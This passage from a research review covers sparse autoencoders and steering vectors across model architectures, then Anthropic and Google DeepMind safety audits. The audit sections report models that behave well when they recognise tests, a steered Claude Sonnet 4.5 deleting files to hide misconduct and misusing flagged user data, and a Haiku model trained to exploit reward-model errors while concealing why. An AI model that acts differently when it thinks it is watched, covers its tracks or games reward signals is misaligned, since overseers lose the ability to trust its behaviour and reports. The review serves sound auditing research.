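The first two results show that the latents carry information the model uses, although doing better than deletion is a modest standard. In the three layers of Qwen3.5 0.8B that Young tested, the median divergence from the original prediction (zero for identical predictions) was between 0.40 and 2.07 with the replacement and between 1.09 and 2.82 with deletion. The paper also gives medians below 0.001 for individual latents, which makes the absolute size of the error hard to judge.

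The special decoder shape also helped less than the headline figure suggests. For comparison, Young trained an ordinary SAE on the flattened state and converted its most active direction into the closest matrix of the required shape. On one layer of Qwen3.5 0.8B, this worked as well as WriteSAE (91.4% against 91.3%), but on Mamba-2 it scored lower in this comparison (76.3% against 82.9%).

The last two rows of the table show failures, since replacement did no better than chance. The SAE for the 4B model reconstructed the state with lower raw error than the SAE for the 0.8B model, so Young blames the training objective, which rewards reconstructing the whole state rather than matching individual updates. These tests used one training recipe on one head of each model, and other training methods might work. The failures also aren't evidence against residual-stream SAEs, which had produced matching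 latents on an earlier version of RWKV.

The dictionaries were also unstable, with fewer than 1% of latents reappearing in another run with a cosine similarity above 0.9. Only 316 of the 2,048 latents in the main SAE were active on the validation text.

Training a residual-stream SAE on a model that mixes recurrent and attention layers is mostly a software problem. *Qwen3.5-4B TopK SAE · Layer 18*, Hugging Face's documentation for one such SAE, notes that two standard tools did not yet support Qwen3.5's architecture, and the developer trained the SAE with other software.

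### Where to put a dictionary in a mixture-of-experts model

A mixture-of-experts layer adds up the outputs of the few experts that its router selects. Researchers can train an SAE on this sum, on each expert's output, or on the residual stream after the layer. The residual stream is the simplest choice because every token passes through it, whichever experts the router selects.

Several developers have released SAEs for mixture-of-experts models. According to Decode Research's *qwen3-30b-a3b-base*, Qwen's public SAEs for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base use the residual stream after each block and have 131,072 latents. A copy of the model's documentation on GitCode lists one SAE for each of the 48 layers and suggests that they are usually reasonable to use on post-trained versions of the model too. Neuronpedia's *fall update* announced BatchTopK SAEs for GPT-OSS-20B, and Goodfire has dictionaries for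 DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking. These releases show that SAEs can be trained on very large mixture-of-experts models, but they don't establish that the latents are as accurate or useful as those for dense models, which would require matched comparisons.

Routing could make reconstruction errors more harmful. When researchers replace an activation with its reconstruction, a small error may cause a later router to select a different expert. Two SAEs with the same explained variance could then damage the model's predictions by very different amounts. Researchers could detect these routing changes by counting how many expert choices differ after the replacement.

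A dictionary in the residual stream also does not show which expert contributed to a latent. An SAE trained on the sum of the experts' outputs can, because taking a dot product with a sum gives the same result as adding up the separate dot products. With two active experts, a latent's encoder direction w gives

w·(g₁f₁ + g₂f₂) = g₁(w·f₁) + g₂(w·f₂)

where f₁ and f₂ are the experts' outputs and g₁ and g₂ are the router's weights. If the two terms are 3 and −1, the first expert promotes the latent and the second partly suppresses it. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) uses SAEs to argue that experts have narrow specialities that people can interpret.

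Another option is to train a separate dictionary for each expert. The dictionary can either reconstruct the expert's output or, like a transcoder, predict it from the input that all the experts share. This takes more text because each expert processes only some of the tokens. If a router chooses 8 of 128 experts for each token, an average expert processes one token in 16, so researchers need 16 times as much text to collect as many activations from it as from a layer that processes every token. They need even more for experts that the router rarely chooses.

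The experts' outputs may be particularly hard to read without a dictionary. A standard expert can write to every entry of the residual stream, so several experts may change the same entry for unrelated reasons. Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Wide Experts*, built a model in which each expert can write to only one entry. They then had a language model describe what activates each entry and scored how specific the descriptions were. They also trained SAEs on the same feed-forward outputs of two of the models:

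| Model | Prediction loss | Specificity of entries | Specificity of SAE latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2.45 | 0.375 | 0.489 |
| Standard mixture of experts | 2.22 | 0.268 | – |
| One entry per expert | 2.42 | 0.523 | 0.556 |

The entries of the redesigned model's layer output were slightly more specific than the dense model's SAE latents, and an SAE increased specificity only a little further. However, the redesigned model predicted text much worse than the standard mixture of experts. The models also had fewer than 400 million parameters, so it is unclear whether large models could get the same benefit with an acceptable trade-off. These output entries are different from the neurons inside experts that Goodfire studied.

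Theory also gives a reason to expect dictionaries to suit these models. *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (Boix-Adsera, 2025) assumes that each activation combines a few directions from a dictionary and that these directions are nearly at right angles to each other. Under these assumptions, a layer with one tiny expert per direction can approximate any linear function if its router selects the experts whose directions are present, a job much like that of an SAE's encoder.

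Boix-Adsera trained mixtures of experts to imitate a middle feed-forward layer in each of three small dense models. The mixtures needed fewer active neurons than ordinary feed-forward layers to reach the same accuracy. This advantage disappeared on random data with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, so it depended on other structure in those activations. The result links sparse dictionaries with routing, but the experiments did not test an SAE on a mixture-of-experts model.

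### Image models and diffusion language models

An SAE for a vision transformer works like one for text, except that each activation belongs to a small patch of an image instead of a token. Researchers label a latent by marking the patches where it is most active. Thasarathan and colleagues also compared the models by generating an image for each one that activates the same latent as strongly as possible. For example, the shapes and textures in DINOv2's images were often larger than those in the other two models' images.

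SAEs can also be used on image models that aren't transformers. According to Thasarathan and colleagues, Gorton used them in 2024 on the early layers of InceptionV1, a convolutional network, and found features that researchers had predicted but not seen. But Li's experiments on DINOv2 and SigLIP showed that image models have the same reliability problems as language models.

Training a sparse autoencoder on a diffusion language model requires more decisions about which activations to use. Many diffusion models start with a passage of blank positions and fill it in over repeated passes, so one position has a different activation on each pass. Researchers have to choose which passes to sample and whether to include positions that are still blank. Some latents may also be active only early or late in the process, and their labels should specify the stage as well as the concept. Matching these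 latents with those of an ordinary language model is harder because a diffusion model can usually use text on both sides of a position, while an ordinary model can use only the text before it.

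## Steering vectors across model families and architectures

A new model needs its own steering vector, just as it needs its own SAE, but a vector takes far less data and compute to build. A few dozen prompts may be enough. The method used to build the vector may still fail in the new model, or work only at a different layer and strength. Some researchers have therefore tested one method on many models, while others have tried to transfer a vector from one model to another.

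### One recipe, many models

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested three methods that earlier papers had tried on only a few models. They used up to 36 transformers from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Only one of the methods adds a vector to the activations:

- **Function vectors** add the average outputs of selected attention heads to the residual stream.
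- **Task vectors** replace the residual stream at one layer with an activation from a prompt that contains worked examples.
- **DoLa** leaves the activations alone. It compares the final layer's token probabilities with those the logit lens gives for an earlier layer, and favours tokens whose probability has risen. The aim is to make answers more factual.

The researchers tested function vectors and task vectors on 11 tasks, such as naming a country's capital or translating a word. They gave each model prompts without examples, applied the vector, and compared the model's accuracy with its accuracy on prompts with five examples. The table shows the share of model–task combinations that reached a given fraction of the five-example accuracy.

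| Method | Half | 90% | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, standard settings | 47% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, best settings | 76% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 35% | 16% |

The results for the best settings are biased upward. For function vectors, the researchers tried every layer, eight strengths and up to eight different counts of attention heads, or as many as 2,048 combinations in a 32-layer model, and reported the best score on 50 test words. Settings chosen on other data would probably score somewhat lower.

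The number of heads needed also differed widely between models. On the capitals task, GPT-J came close to its best result with a function vector built from two heads. With Mistral 7B, the vector had no effect until it was built from 128 heads, and results kept improving up to 512. A handful of heads therefore seems to carry a task in some models but not in others.

DoLa did worse. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it raised the accuracy of two of the ten models tested (Llama 1 7B and Pythia 6.9B), lowered it for three and left five unchanged. The paper's appendix gives a lower starting score for one of the three, Qwen 2 7B, and by that score the model would have improved. On a second test of factual accuracy, only Llama 1 (up five percentage points) and Pythia (down three) changed by more than one point.

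The original DoLa study used only Llama 1 models and a scoring rule that favoured longer answers. Da Silva and colleagues found that, in most models, the probabilities of right and wrong answers start to rise at the same layer. In those models, an earlier layer gives DoLa little useful information.

A comparison of the models' layer and head counts, vocabulary sizes, activation functions and other architectural details showed no pattern in the failures. The models also differed in training data and methods, so this comparison could easily have missed a real architectural cause.

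### How a map carries a vector

Researchers cannot copy a steering vector directly into a model whose residual stream has a different number of dimensions or different axes. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar found that a direction for cognitive biases controlled an ordinary chat model but did not carry over cleanly to a reasoning model, even though the two had the same architecture. They used the same protocol for both models, so a different steering strength might have worked better on the reasoning model.

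Researchers can get around the mismatch by learning a map between the two sets of activations:

h_B ≈ M h_A + b

Here h_A and h_B are the activations of models A and B on the same text, M is a matrix and b is a fixed vector. Suppose A is the two-dimensional model from the earlier example, whose cheerful and gloomy averages are (4, 1) and (1, 2). Suppose M turns any activation (x, y) into (y, 2x, x + y), so B has three dimensions. The averages become (1, 8, 5) + b and (2, 2, 3) + b, and their difference is (−1, 6, 2). Applying M to A's steering vector, v = (3, −1), gives the same result. This is because b cancels in the subtraction, so the steering vector for B is Mv.

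To estimate M and b, researchers run the same texts through both models and usually fit a ridge regression, which is ordinary least squares with a penalty on large weights. The texts need no labels. The two models may split a text into different tokens, but using only the activation at the last token of each text avoids this problem. *PRISM* (2026) first reduces each model's activations to their main directions of variation, so the regression has fewer numbers to estimate.

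Sadeghi and Becker (2026) explain in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that transferring a probe from model A to model B requires a map in the opposite direction from the one used for a steering vector. The probe computes a score w·h_A, but only h_B is available in model B. If a second map estimates h_A as N h_B + c, the score becomes (Nᵀw)·h_B plus a constant, so B's probe is Nᵀw.

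Earlier studies also used maps of this kind. *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (2023) learned a map between the word embeddings of two models and used it to transfer a steering matrix from GPT-2 Large to models with 124 million to 6 billion parameters. In 2025, Oozeer and colleagues transferred vectors for refusal and for removing backdoors (hidden triggers that cause bad behaviour) between models with up to 3 billion parameters, training each map on data from the task itself.

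### The data a map needs

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, varied the texts used to fit the map. They studied all 110 ordered pairs of 11 chat models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They used one direction, a difference of means for refusal, to make models refuse harmless requests. They used another to score candidate answers to multiple-choice science questions, without any steering.

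They measured recovery, the effect of a direction carried over from another model as a share of the effect of the target model's own direction. A negative value means that the carried direction did worse than no steering.

| Texts used to fit the map | Refusal steering | Choosing science answers |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems | 2% | −66% |
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% | 16% |
| Ordinary questions and similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% |
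| Ordinary questions and prompts from the task | 102% | 88% |

Random directions of the same length recovered at most 1% of the refusal effect, so the carried vector did more than disturb the model.

Ridge regression explains much of this pattern. If model A's activations on the training texts never vary along some direction, the data can't determine where that direction maps in model B, and the ridge penalty sets its image to zero. Suppose a steering vector has two equal components at right angles, and the activations vary strongly along only one of them. The map keeps that component and drops the other. The remaining component is 1/√2 (about 0.71) times as long as the original vector and points 45 degrees away from it.

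Armstrong and colleagues call this ratio coverage and can compute it without any labels from the target model. Refusal vectors with a coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99% of the effect on average, while those below 0.8 recovered 4%. Including the right subject is not enough. The ordinary questions included 600 from the same science test, but without the candidate answers that the direction is used to score.

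For refusal, adding just 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts raised average recovery to 102%, and 97% of the runs recovered at least 80%. But refusal vectors built directly in the target model from the same 32 prompts recovered 97%, so carrying the vector over saves no work in this case. It is more useful when labels are scarce. The carried science direction was about as useful as 25 labelled questions in the target model.

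Armstrong and colleagues take the refusal result as evidence that the models share a mechanism. The 102% figure is weak evidence for this, because a map fitted on harmful and harmless prompts learns how the target's activations differ between the two groups. Any source activations that clearly separated the groups might then produce nearly the right vector, whatever their role in the source model. The 54% figure is better evidence, because that map was fitted only on ordinary questions.

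Sadeghi and Becker also kept the concept out of the map's training data. They fitted maps between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B on 12,800 neutral texts, then used them to transfer difference-of-means vectors for truthfulness and positive sentiment between models. At strengths that changed predictions on unrelated text by the same amount, the transferred vectors had 44–93% of the effect of the target model's own vectors.

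Probes kept 81–91% of their above-chance accuracy and did better than steering vectors in 11 of 12 comparisons. Some of that gap comes from the accuracy scale, because the target models' own probes scored close to its maximum. The maps also predicted activations less accurately on the concept texts than on neutral text, so part of the lost steering effect may come from errors in the maps rather than differences between the models.

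Limited coverage may also explain a failure between two models of the same family. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) transferred probes, steering vectors and SAE weights between models of different sizes. Initializing a larger model's SAE with a smaller model's SAE weights could halve the compute needed to train it. But some of the transferred vectors that control the output language were almost useless. For the Bulgarian–English and Czech–English pairs, Gemma 2 2B's own vectors reached accuracies of 31% and 42%, while vectors transferred from the 9B model reached 1% and 2%. Vectors for languages that are common in web text transferred better.

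Agarwal's *Cross-architecture steering transfer in language models* (2026) is more encouraging. According to Armstrong and colleagues, Agarwal found that steering carried over between architectures for most concepts in models above about 1.7 billion parameters, and less well in smaller models.

Armstrong and colleagues saw no such threshold. Their two smallest refusal targets, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, recovered 97% and 102%. Agarwal also measured success by win rate at a chosen strength. As Pinto argues, a result at a single strength cannot show whether a vector has lost some of its effect or only needs a different coefficient.

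The strength and layer settings for a steering vector do not carry over to another model with the vector. Armstrong and colleagues measured steering strength relative to the usual length of each model's activations, which should remove one of the main reasons coefficients differ. The strength needed to make a model refuse half of the harmless requests still ranged from 0.1 in Gemma 2 27B to 0.8 in Llama 3.1 70B. Most models responded to steering halfway through their layers, but Qwen2.5 72B never refused when steered there and always refused when steered three quarters of the way through. The researchers found these settings with each target model's own refusal vector, so a user who has only the transferred vector would still have to search for them.

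### Whether the right vector matters

A transferred steering vector can change a model's behaviour without representing the intended concept, so transfer experiments need control vectors for comparison. Armstrong and colleagues cite an experiment in which Syed (2026) used ridge regression to transfer a direction for misaligned behaviour across four model families. The transferred direction changed the models' replies, but random directions and directions orthogonal to it changed them about as much.

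Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, show that this problem can arise even when researchers build the vector in the model they steer. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B ten worked examples each, with the answers shuffled, then added a function vector to restore the correct task. The task was translating English words into Spanish for Llama and putting verbs into the past tense for Qwen.

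The score measures how much the vector raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one. A score of 1 means the vector gave the same gain as replacing the last token's activations, at the steered layer and every later one, with those from a prompt with correct examples.

In Llama, the function vector for the task being tested scored 0.824, while four other directions of the same length scored between −0.316 and 0.085. In Qwen, the matching vector scored only 0.544, lower than three other directions built from the models' activations, which scored between 0.612 and 0.665. One of those three was the function vector for a different task. A random direction scored 0.175. The effect in Qwen therefore depended on more than the vector's length, but it did not require the function vector for the task being tested.

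This is not yet evidence of a general difference between Llama and Qwen, because the researchers tested one task per model and the tasks differed. They also steered Qwen more strongly, with a vector 77 times as long as the typical change in activation between a shuffled and a correct prompt, compared with 26 times in Llama. When they shrank the vectors to the size of that change, the scores fell to 0.007 in Qwen and 0.017 in Llama. Such large vectors probably work in some way other than recreating the activation that the examples would have produced. A transfer study that uses equally large vectors needs the same kind of controls.

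### Recurrent and hybrid models

Most of these models are transformers. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) ran an early test of steering on models without attention. They applied Panickssery and colleagues' difference-of-means method to Mamba 2.8B and RWKV-v5 7B, using the same seven behaviours and multiple-choice questions. They compared Mamba with BTLM 3B, a transformer trained on the same text, and compared RWKV with Llama 2 7B Chat.

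The steering method needed no changes, and middle layers worked best in all four models. Steering had moderate effects, changing the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.20 in BTLM. It had little or no effect on sycophancy or refusal in either model. RWKV responded less strongly than Llama 2 for some behaviours, but more consistently.

These figures overstate the effect of steering in every model, because the researchers reported the layer with the highest probability when they added the vector and the layer with the lowest when they subtracted it. With results selected this way, a vector with random effects would also appear to work in both directions. RWKV's results are more convincing because the effect had the same direction at most layers.

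Recurrent models can also be steered through the state that carries information from token to token. Paulo and colleagues did this by computing a difference of means for the state and adding it to the state. In one example, a single change to RWKV's state just before its reply made it tell a story in French. Steering the state and the residual stream together worked slightly better than steering either alone, but the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the two. One likely reason is that adding a vector to the residual stream already changes what later layers write into their states.

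A newer method for state-space models multiplies activations instead of adding a vector. Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, looked for a layer in Mamba 130M that seemed to restrict the flow of information. They selected 668 of the layer's 768 activation components and multiplied each by 5 or 2, depending on how much removing it worsened the model's predictions. Across seven models and six benchmarks, scores rose by an average of 8.27%.

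They used general text to choose the layer and multipliers separately for each model, but did not retune them for each benchmark. They aimed to improve overall performance, so the result does not show that multiplication can push a model towards a chosen behaviour. The intervention amplifies 87% of the components, which is close to amplifying the whole layer.

Sadeghi and Becker provide some evidence on hybrids, because they tested a model from the Qwen3.5 family, which mixes recurrent and attention layers. They built a vector from questions that a model could not answer and used it to make the model say "I don't know" more often. On questions where the model's wrong answers varied between attempts, this response became 30 percentage points more common in Qwen, 44 in Llama and 18 in Gemma. The method therefore worked about as well in the hybrid as in the two transformers. Sentiment vectors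 transferred to Qwen from Llama and from Gemma also had at least 80% of the effect of Qwen's own vector.

Steering can also work on diffusion language models. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) used it to control refusals in LLaDA 8B.

### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, a steering vector can also affect the routing. Suppose a router picks the expert with the highest score, and two experts score 2.0 and 1.8. If each unit of the steering coefficient lowers the higher score by 0.1 and raises the lower one by 0.1, the router switches experts once the coefficient passes 1. Researchers could separate this effect from the vector's direct effect by rerunning the steered model with the original choice of experts held fixed.

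The main evidence that steering works despite the routing comes from the experiments described earlier, in which researchers steered DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-OSS-20B with learned latents. To find out whether steering is as reliable in these models as in dense ones, researchers would need to test the same behaviours in both, with a similar amount of tuning, and count the failures.

### What carried over in each study

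The table separates the recipe, its settings and the vector itself. A dash means that the result does not settle the question.

| Study | Recipe | Settings | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Da Silva and colleagues, function vectors | In about half of model–task combinations, counting 90% of five-example accuracy as success | No | – |
| Agarwal | – | – | Yes, for most concepts in models above 1.7 billion parameters |
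| Armstrong and colleagues, refusal | In 10 of 11 models | Layer in most models, strength in few | Through a map, with 54% to 102% of the effect |
| Sadeghi and Becker | In all three models | Gemma needed a tenth of the relative strength | Through a map, with 44% to 93% of the effect |
| Chen and colleagues, language control | In both sizes | – | Through a map, but poorly for some languages |
| Shih and colleagues | In both models, but specific to the task only in Llama | No | – |
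| Paulo and colleagues | In both recurrent models, for some behaviours | Middle layers worked best throughout | – |
| Mohan and colleagues | Yes, with multiplication instead of addition | No | – |

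## Use in safety audits and the laboratories' own verdicts

In a safety audit, researchers use whatever methods seem helpful to look for problems in a particular model, usually before its release. A successful audit is evidence that a method was useful for one question about one model. It can't show how often the method misses problems, because nobody has a complete list of the model's problems to compare with. Anthropic conducted the audits described below on its own models.

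### Steering against test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report released with the model in 2025, describes what the company believes was the first audit of a frontier model's internals before release. In tests, the model almost never took misaligned actions (those against its developers' intentions, such as sabotage). But it often wrote that the situation looked like a test, so it might behave worse in situations it took to be real. Discarding the replies with such remarks would not rule this out, because a model could recognise a test without mentioning it.

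The researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of one snapshot, a copy of the model saved partway through its later training. They used the same SAE on other snapshots after checking that its reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable. The SAE carried over, but only between versions of one model, and a stable error doesn't prove that every latent kept its meaning.

The researchers used this SAE to compare an early snapshot of the model with the final version. On the misalignment tests, the latents whose activity rose most included ones for fake or suspicious content, fiction, machine-generated text and discussions of AI safety. Latent activity on ordinary documents hardly changed. For one set of tests, the researchers measured activity only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about testing could not have caused the rise.

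They next steered the model away from recognising tests by steering against 14 vectors, one at a time, at every token. Ten were decoder directions of SAE latents, including the four just described. Each of the other four came from one pair of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and the same sentence with "real" instead of "fictional". The researchers chose the steering strengths by trial and error and excluded replies that a classifier marked as garbled.

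The main test used 100 invented scenarios that tempt the model to do something wrong. In one, the model has been sharing its employer's techniques with students. A scan is about to expose this, but the model can delete the files without leaving a record. Without steering, it refused to. When the researchers steered it away from "undergoing testing", it completed its routine tasks and then deleted the files.

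| Test | Replies that mention testing, unsteered | Misaligned, unsteered | Misaligned, steered | Misaligned, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting scenarios | over 80% | 0% | 0–9%, depending on the vector | about 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | at most a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

On the tempting scenarios, all 14 vectors made the model remark on testing less often, but most led to misaligned actions in 5% of cases or fewer. As a control, the researchers steered with ten randomly chosen latents at the same vector length. These reduced the remarks less and produced no misaligned actions, in about 1,000 runs if each latent covered all 100 scenarios, so steering strongly in an arbitrary direction does not explain the result. The control is a weaker comparison for the four prompt-pair vectors, because the researchers did not scale those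 to the same length.

Anthropic concluded that test recognition explains some but not all of the model's good behaviour, since even under the worst steering setting it took misaligned actions less often than Claude Sonnet 4. An earlier snapshot was more sensitive to the same steering and sometimes exceeded Claude Sonnet 4's rate. Later training therefore probably improved the model in ways that don't depend on recognising tests.

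The researchers also steered the model during 50 longer conversations with an automated auditor. Steering with either the latent for fake or suspicious content or the fictional-versus-real vector increased several kinds of concerning behaviour, and the strongest effects were well above those of random latents. The steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios and did not pursue goals of its own. In one case, it trained a content filter on user data marked "do not use" and acknowledged that this broke the rules.

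It is still unclear why the steering worked. A vector might combine test recognition with something closer to ethics, so that subtracting it removes both. The researchers thought this unlikely because their prompt pairs don't mention good or bad behaviour, but they could not rule it out. Steering may also have damaged the model's reasoning. In the file scenario, the model deleted the files without the deliberation that usually comes before such an action.

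To test whether these latents matter without steering, the researchers collected 1,000 replies from the earlier snapshot and examined those that did not mention testing. The activity of the four latents was a weak but better-than-chance predictor of which of these replies were misaligned. The latents therefore explain little of the variation in the model's ordinary behaviour, even though strong steering with some of them can change it.

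*Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, mentioned earlier, reports steering the same model. Anthropic presents the study as part of its move from mapping mechanisms to explaining how real models behave. It is a second case in which steering revealed what can influence a production model.

### Natural language autoencoders

An auditor who uses an SAE has to work out what a list of active latents means. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replace the latents with sentences. They train two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of one token's embedding and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to produce the original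 activation. Training minimises

loss = ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

where h is the activation scaled to length one, V is the verbaliser and R is the reconstructor. This is the reconstruction loss of an SAE, with a passage of text where the latent strengths would be.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, because its output is a sequence of separate tokens that can't change by the tiny amounts ordinary gradient descent requires. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

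This loss does not require the text to be readable, and a verbaliser writes nonsense without initial fine-tuning. The researchers therefore first fine-tuned both models on Claude's summaries of the text behind each activation. After this step, the reconstructions explained 30–40% of the variance, which rose to 60–80% with the main training. The researchers also added a penalty to keep the descriptions readable. To check whether the descriptions contained a hidden code, they paraphrased them or translated them into French, which barely worsened the reconstructions.

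The reconstructor can also produce steering vectors. To make one, a researcher edits a description, passes both versions through the reconstructor, and subtracts one result from the other. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet about a man who grabs a carrot, and planned to end it with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse and steered the model with the resulting vector. The new rhyme appeared about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

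### Tracing misbehaviour in Claude Opus 4.6

During training, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the reply was in Russian, and the descriptions referred to Russian well before the model wrote any, as if the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples were faulty, with the prompt translated into English but the reply left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples, which are much stronger evidence for this explanation than the descriptions alone.

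In another case, SAE latents helped to explain the misbehaviour. A user gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and told it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The latents' descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before it called the tool. Its silence about the conflict could look like deception, but the descriptions referred to deception only at the token where it gave its answer.

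Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this account with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE latent contributes to a particular output. Latents for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model read the problem. They outweighed a latent for numbers ending in 92, which was active on the tool's output. The model therefore probably relied on its own calculation and did not plan to deceive the user. The graph explains where 491 came from better than it explains why the model did not mention the conflict.

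The researchers also returned to the Sonnet 4.5 audit's question of whether a model recognises tests without mentioning it. They took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's replies and counted the reply if the description of any token referred to a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of replies counted, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned testing. In real coding sessions the figure was 4% (two of 50), and both were about designing evaluations. Steering against test recognition lowered the count, and making the prompts more realistic lowered it or left it the same.

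The absolute numbers mean little, because the count depends on how many tokens the researchers sample. With 50 tokens sampled per reply, if one description in 1,000 wrongly mentioned a test, about 5% of replies would be counted by mistake. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the method counted fewer replies than openly mentioned testing, because 50 tokens from a reply of several thousand often miss the relevant passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

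### An audit with a known answer

Researchers can count how often audits miss a flaw by planting one in a model and checking which audits find it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Marks and others had trained to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score replies during training. Marks and others first trained the model on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 such errors. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal why it did so.

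An AI agent had to find out that the model knew it was exploiting documented errors. The researchers gave the agent different combinations of tools. The SAE and the natural language autoencoder were trained on activations from the same layer, using data that did not include the invented study.

| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding the natural language autoencoder | Effect of adding the SAE |
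|---|---|---|
| None | Agents could find the root cause | No reliable gain |
| Pretraining documents only | No gain, because searching worked well alone | No reliable gain |
| All stages of training | Agents succeeded more often | No reliable gain |

The SAE had latents for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but agents did not find one for the idea that connected them. In an earlier experiment by Bricken and others, agents could succeed when given an SAE trained on the documents about the invented study. The failure therefore seems to come from a gap in the SAE's dictionary, much like the one Google DeepMind found when it tried to detect harmful intent.

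The natural language autoencoder had an advantage over the SAE because both its parts began as copies of the flawed model, whose weights already held information about the invented study. An auditor could copy a real model and have the same advantage. But when a description names the study, it is hard to tell whether the information came from the activation or from the verbaliser's own weights. Running the same verbaliser on activations from an ordinary Haiku model would help to distinguish these sources.

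The choice of layer also mattered. The researchers used a layer just before the middle of the model, where an earlier study had found a latent for reward-model errors. Descriptions from a layer two thirds of the way through mentioned particular habits but never reward models. An auditor without that earlier study could easily have chosen the wrong layer. The tool also did little to help agents find more of the individual habits. All the runs used one model with one planted flaw, so even a perfect success rate would not show how many flaws the same agents would miss in other models.

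### False descriptions and their cost

The verbaliser often invents details. Given a text about Korean historical records, it named a source that the text did not mention. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, while the quality of the writing declined. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers could check claims about the input text, but not descriptions of what the model was planning or suspecting. The verbaliser may also add inferences that the activation does not contain.

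An SAE is less likely than a natural language autoencoder to invent things, since its encoder is little more than a matrix multiplication. It also takes far less compute to run. A natural language autoencoder generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript takes about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer transcripts, which real audits often involve. The reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 GPUs when training a natural language autoencoder for Gemma 3 27B.

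The trained tool seems to transfer between fine-tuned versions of the same model, as the SAE did between snapshots of Sonnet 4.5, but the researchers did not study this carefully. A model from another family would need a new pair of networks.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It would now choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress on proxy tasks, tests researchers can run today that resemble the eventual goal.

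Neel Nanda, who leads the team, gave the reasons in a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team had spent most of 2024 on SAEs. In the first half of that year, it tried to improve reconstruction and interpretability scores, and Nanda doubts that it learned much from this. It made more progress once it asked what SAEs could do. They were good at suggesting unexpected explanations, but worse than probes and steering vectors when the team already knew which concept it wanted, as in the tests of harmful intent described earlier.

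Nanda's main example of useful work is the Sonnet 4.5 audit, particularly that a difference between two prompts was enough to change the model's behaviour. This credits steering fairly but omits part of what SAEs contributed. One of the two most broadly effective vectors in the longer conversations was an SAE latent, which the researchers found by comparing snapshots, without deciding beforehand what to look for.

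The team now recommends what it calls method minimalism. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* advises researchers to first try prompting, steering, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and to turn to a more complicated method, such as an SAE, only if these fail on the task at hand. The team did not give up on SAEs altogether. McDougall and Conmy, who co-wrote the statement, also worked on Gemma Scope 2.

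The change reflects a wider loss of confidence. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports that Nanda no longer sees a path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that researchers can almost never predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, citing Newton and Darwin. Nanda's approach leaves some room for this by letting researchers follow their curiosity, but after about two weeks they should look for a task that tests whether they have found anything true and useful. A theory that takes years to become useful would be hard to justify under that test.

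### Anthropic's priorities and its continued use of SAEs

Anthropic announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, that the team's main aim had been to break networks into interpretable parts and explain how the parts work together. The team now concentrates on research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, especially detecting misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It still studies how models think and generalise.

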